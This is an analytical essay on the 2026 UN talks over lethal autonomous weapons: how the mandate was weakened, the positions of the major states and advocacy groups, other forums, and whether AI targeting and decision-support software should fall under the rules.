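Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the proposal changed during the week. A clear majority backed it at first. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. During the night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, which were gone by 3:30.

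The parties agreed instead that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. According to Jurist, the group will draft the contents and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and that decision will also need consensus.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). He has a point, because the 2023 mandate was only for elements of an instrument, and the new one is for the instrument itself, by a fixed date. But a government that opposes binding rules gave up very little, because it can take part for two years, weaken the text and still refuse a protocol at the end.

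### What each side wants

The United States favours voluntary guidelines and argues that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who said the US position hardened during 2026. Washington also formally asked at least six countries to back it on the draft. In the General Assembly, it supported the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons but voted against the resolutions of 2025 and 2026.

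Human Rights Watch's complaint about the prohibitions partly supports the American argument, since a treaty that mostly restates existing law adds little. The limits on area, duration and number of attacks would add more. The law of war requires feasible precautions but does not list those limits, and commanders from different countries could disagree about what the law requires when a drone searches for six hours.

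Russia makes the same argument from existing law and adds that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also insists on consensus. It blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, and its objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal meetings being cancelled. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Le Poidevin lists India and Turkey among the states that also prefer guidelines.

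China's position is weaker than it sounds. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics: a lethal payload, no human control at any point in the mission, no way to stop the weapon once it starts, indiscriminate killing, and the ability to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be prohibited, any weapon that can be stopped after it starts would fall outside the ban. China abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and it was not among the five states (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) that voted against the one in October 2026.

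The seven sponsors want a protocol that builds on the expert group's text, and their proposal left the specific prohibitions to the negotiations. Their main argument is that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," in the words of the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, quoted in Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, also wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and for limits on the rest. It said it regrets that the conference failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

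Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year deadline. Before the conference, it called any mandate that did not aim for a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Afterwards, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk.

### Could a treaty start somewhere else?

Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be prepared to leave the CCW, The Express Tribune reports. Governments have done this before. After CCW talks produced only limited restrictions on landmines in 1996, a group of states negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines the following year. In 2013, after three countries blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, the General Assembly adopted it by a vote. The disarmament group Article 36 had already pointed to the Assembly in 2024 as a place where nobody could block progress.

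Such a treaty could be much stricter than anything Russia or the United States would accept, but neither would have to join. Both countries, like China, have stayed out of the mine ban. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left it since late 2025. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from members who feared an enemy that had not signed. It might still discourage sales and make the weapons harder to defend politically, as the mine ban did, but it would have the least effect on the countries with the most advanced weapons.

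Even a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Consensus guarantees that the major powers agree to the wording, but they can still decline to ratify it.

### Wider but weaker agreements

Other international efforts cover military AI as a whole. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on the subject, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI. It also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, particularly on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which include much of what the CCW leaves out. A second resolution in 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. Neither resolution is binding, and the exchanges have no mandate to draft rules.

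The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring together governments, companies and researchers. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final list of principles. The United States endorsed the Seoul document but did not sign the A Coruña principles, and China signed neither.

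The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States published in its final form in November 2023, explicitly covers decision support systems, from headquarters tools to software that combines surveillance data. Its signatories agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses and that systems should have well-defined purposes and proper testing. They also agree to train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits and reduce automation bias. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

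On paper, the declaration therefore does better than the CCW draft at covering an officer who reviews nominated targets, but it requires no inspections or reports and sets no penalties. The United States wrote it, and less than three years later American officials told Bloomberg that staff had trusted the Maven software too much before the strike on the school in Minab. Their account does not prove that the Pentagon skipped the training, and the declaration gives outsiders little means of checking.

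Binding laws on AI in general have military exemptions. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence.

### Five uses and the forums that cover them

In the table, "voluntary" means a political commitment or recommendation without legal force. The table includes the law of war because it already binds armed forces, although none of its rules were written for AI.

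| Use | Existing law of war | CCW talks | General Assembly | REAIM summits | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Binding when it informs an attack | None | Voluntary, in general terms | Voluntary, in general terms | Voluntary; covers decision support |
| Target nomination | Binding duty to verify the target | None if a person approves each target | Voluntary, in general terms | Voluntary, in general terms | Voluntary; covers decision support |
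| Autonomous attack | Binding | Draft rules; legal force undecided | Voluntary; separate resolutions call for negotiations | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Advice to leaders in a crisis | None on the advice itself | None | Voluntary, in general terms | Voluntary, in general terms | Voluntary; covers decision support |
| Nuclear use | Binding on any attack | None; the treaty is about conventional weapons | Voluntary; resolution of December 2025 | Voluntary; pledge in the 2024 document | General principles only |

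Autonomous attack is the only use for which states have a mandate to draft detailed rules. States have made specific pledges of human control over nuclear use, but the wording varies. Only general principles cover the other three uses.

The international debate has covered the use of AI to advise leaders in a crisis least. The law of war applies only once an armed conflict exists, so it does not regulate how a cabinet decides whether to start one. The UN Charter restricts the use of force but does not regulate how leaders reach their decisions. No rule about AI prohibits a government from consulting a language model that recommends nuclear threats in a fifth of its answers.

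### Should the talks include decision support?

The best argument for widening the talks is that the draft definition would be easy to evade. If rules apply only when nobody intervenes, an army could take a targeting system that would otherwise count as an autonomous weapon and remove it from the treaty by giving an officer 18 seconds to click "approve" for each target. On the functional view of decisions, very little would have changed. A treaty could even make matters worse by rewarding governments for nominal human approval.

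Blanchard and Bruun also see practical advantages in using the existing talks in Geneva. Delegates there have spent a decade on how people supervise complex machines, and much of what they have learned applies to decision support. Measures such as a responsible chain of command, audit trails and investigations of harmful incidents would suit both autonomous weapons and decision support. Using these talks would also save the cost of setting up a new forum.

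Opponents of extending the rules to decision support can argue that it is hard to define what they would cover. Decision support includes weather forecasts, maps, translation and ammunition spreadsheets. If a treaty covered all software that informs an attack, armed forces would either breach it constantly or ignore it. If it covered only "high-risk" software, each government would decide for itself what counted as high-risk.

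Rules on autonomous weapons are also easier to enforce than rules on how officers use AI. Investigators who recover a drone may be able to establish whether it had a radio link and what its computer could do. They cannot establish how long an officer spent looking at a screen, because the only record is in the headquarters of the army they are investigating. The advantage is limited, though, since a software change can be enough to make a drone autonomous.

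Politics may matter most in deciding whether to add decision support to the talks. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" for a treaty about weapons, so it is unlikely to accept a treaty about intelligence software. Governments that now support a protocol might hesitate if it exposed how they choose targets. Adding decision support could also give opponents a respectable reason to restart the discussion. Blanchard and Bruun add that talks which deliberately ignore what technology a weapon uses could miss the problems specific to AI.

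Much of the objection about definitions disappears if the subject is target nomination instead of all decision support. A rule could apply only to software that proposes a particular person or object for attack. It would clearly cover Gospel, and it would cover Lavender if the published accounts of it are right. It would not cover a terrain map or a program like GIS Arta, which finds a gun for a target that someone has already reported. Some cases would be hard, such as a language model that highlights "points of interest" for analysts, but the definition of an autonomous weapon has hard cases too.

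The CCW has also regulated procedures without banning any weapon. Its 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war requires the parties to a conflict to clear unexploded munitions and, as far as practicable, to record what they fired and where. A similar rule could require armed forces to log how reviewers handled the targets that software proposed. Outsiders would still depend on governments to keep honest records, but investigators would know which documents ought to exist.

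Blanchard and Bruun say states could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach to it. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options, and recommend that states consider whether they need a separate process. Given the CCW's record, a separate process looks better than adding the whole subject to a mandate that barely survived. A separate forum could work on target nomination without delaying rules on weapons, and it would not have to adopt the CCW's consensus rule. But the states with the most advanced targeting software could refuse to take part, just as the United States and China did not endorse the final document in A Coruña.

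The expert group could still close the most obvious loophole on its own by basing its definition of "intervention" on the functional view, so that a hurried or nominal approval would not count. That would bring such systems back under the rules without regulating maps or spreadsheets. Armies would object that the treaty might then cover the same air-defence battery at some points in a night and not at others, depending on how busy its crew was. That would make a ban on owning a weapon unworkable, but it is less of a problem for rules on use, because the law of war already requires commanders to judge whether each attack is lawful in the circumstances.
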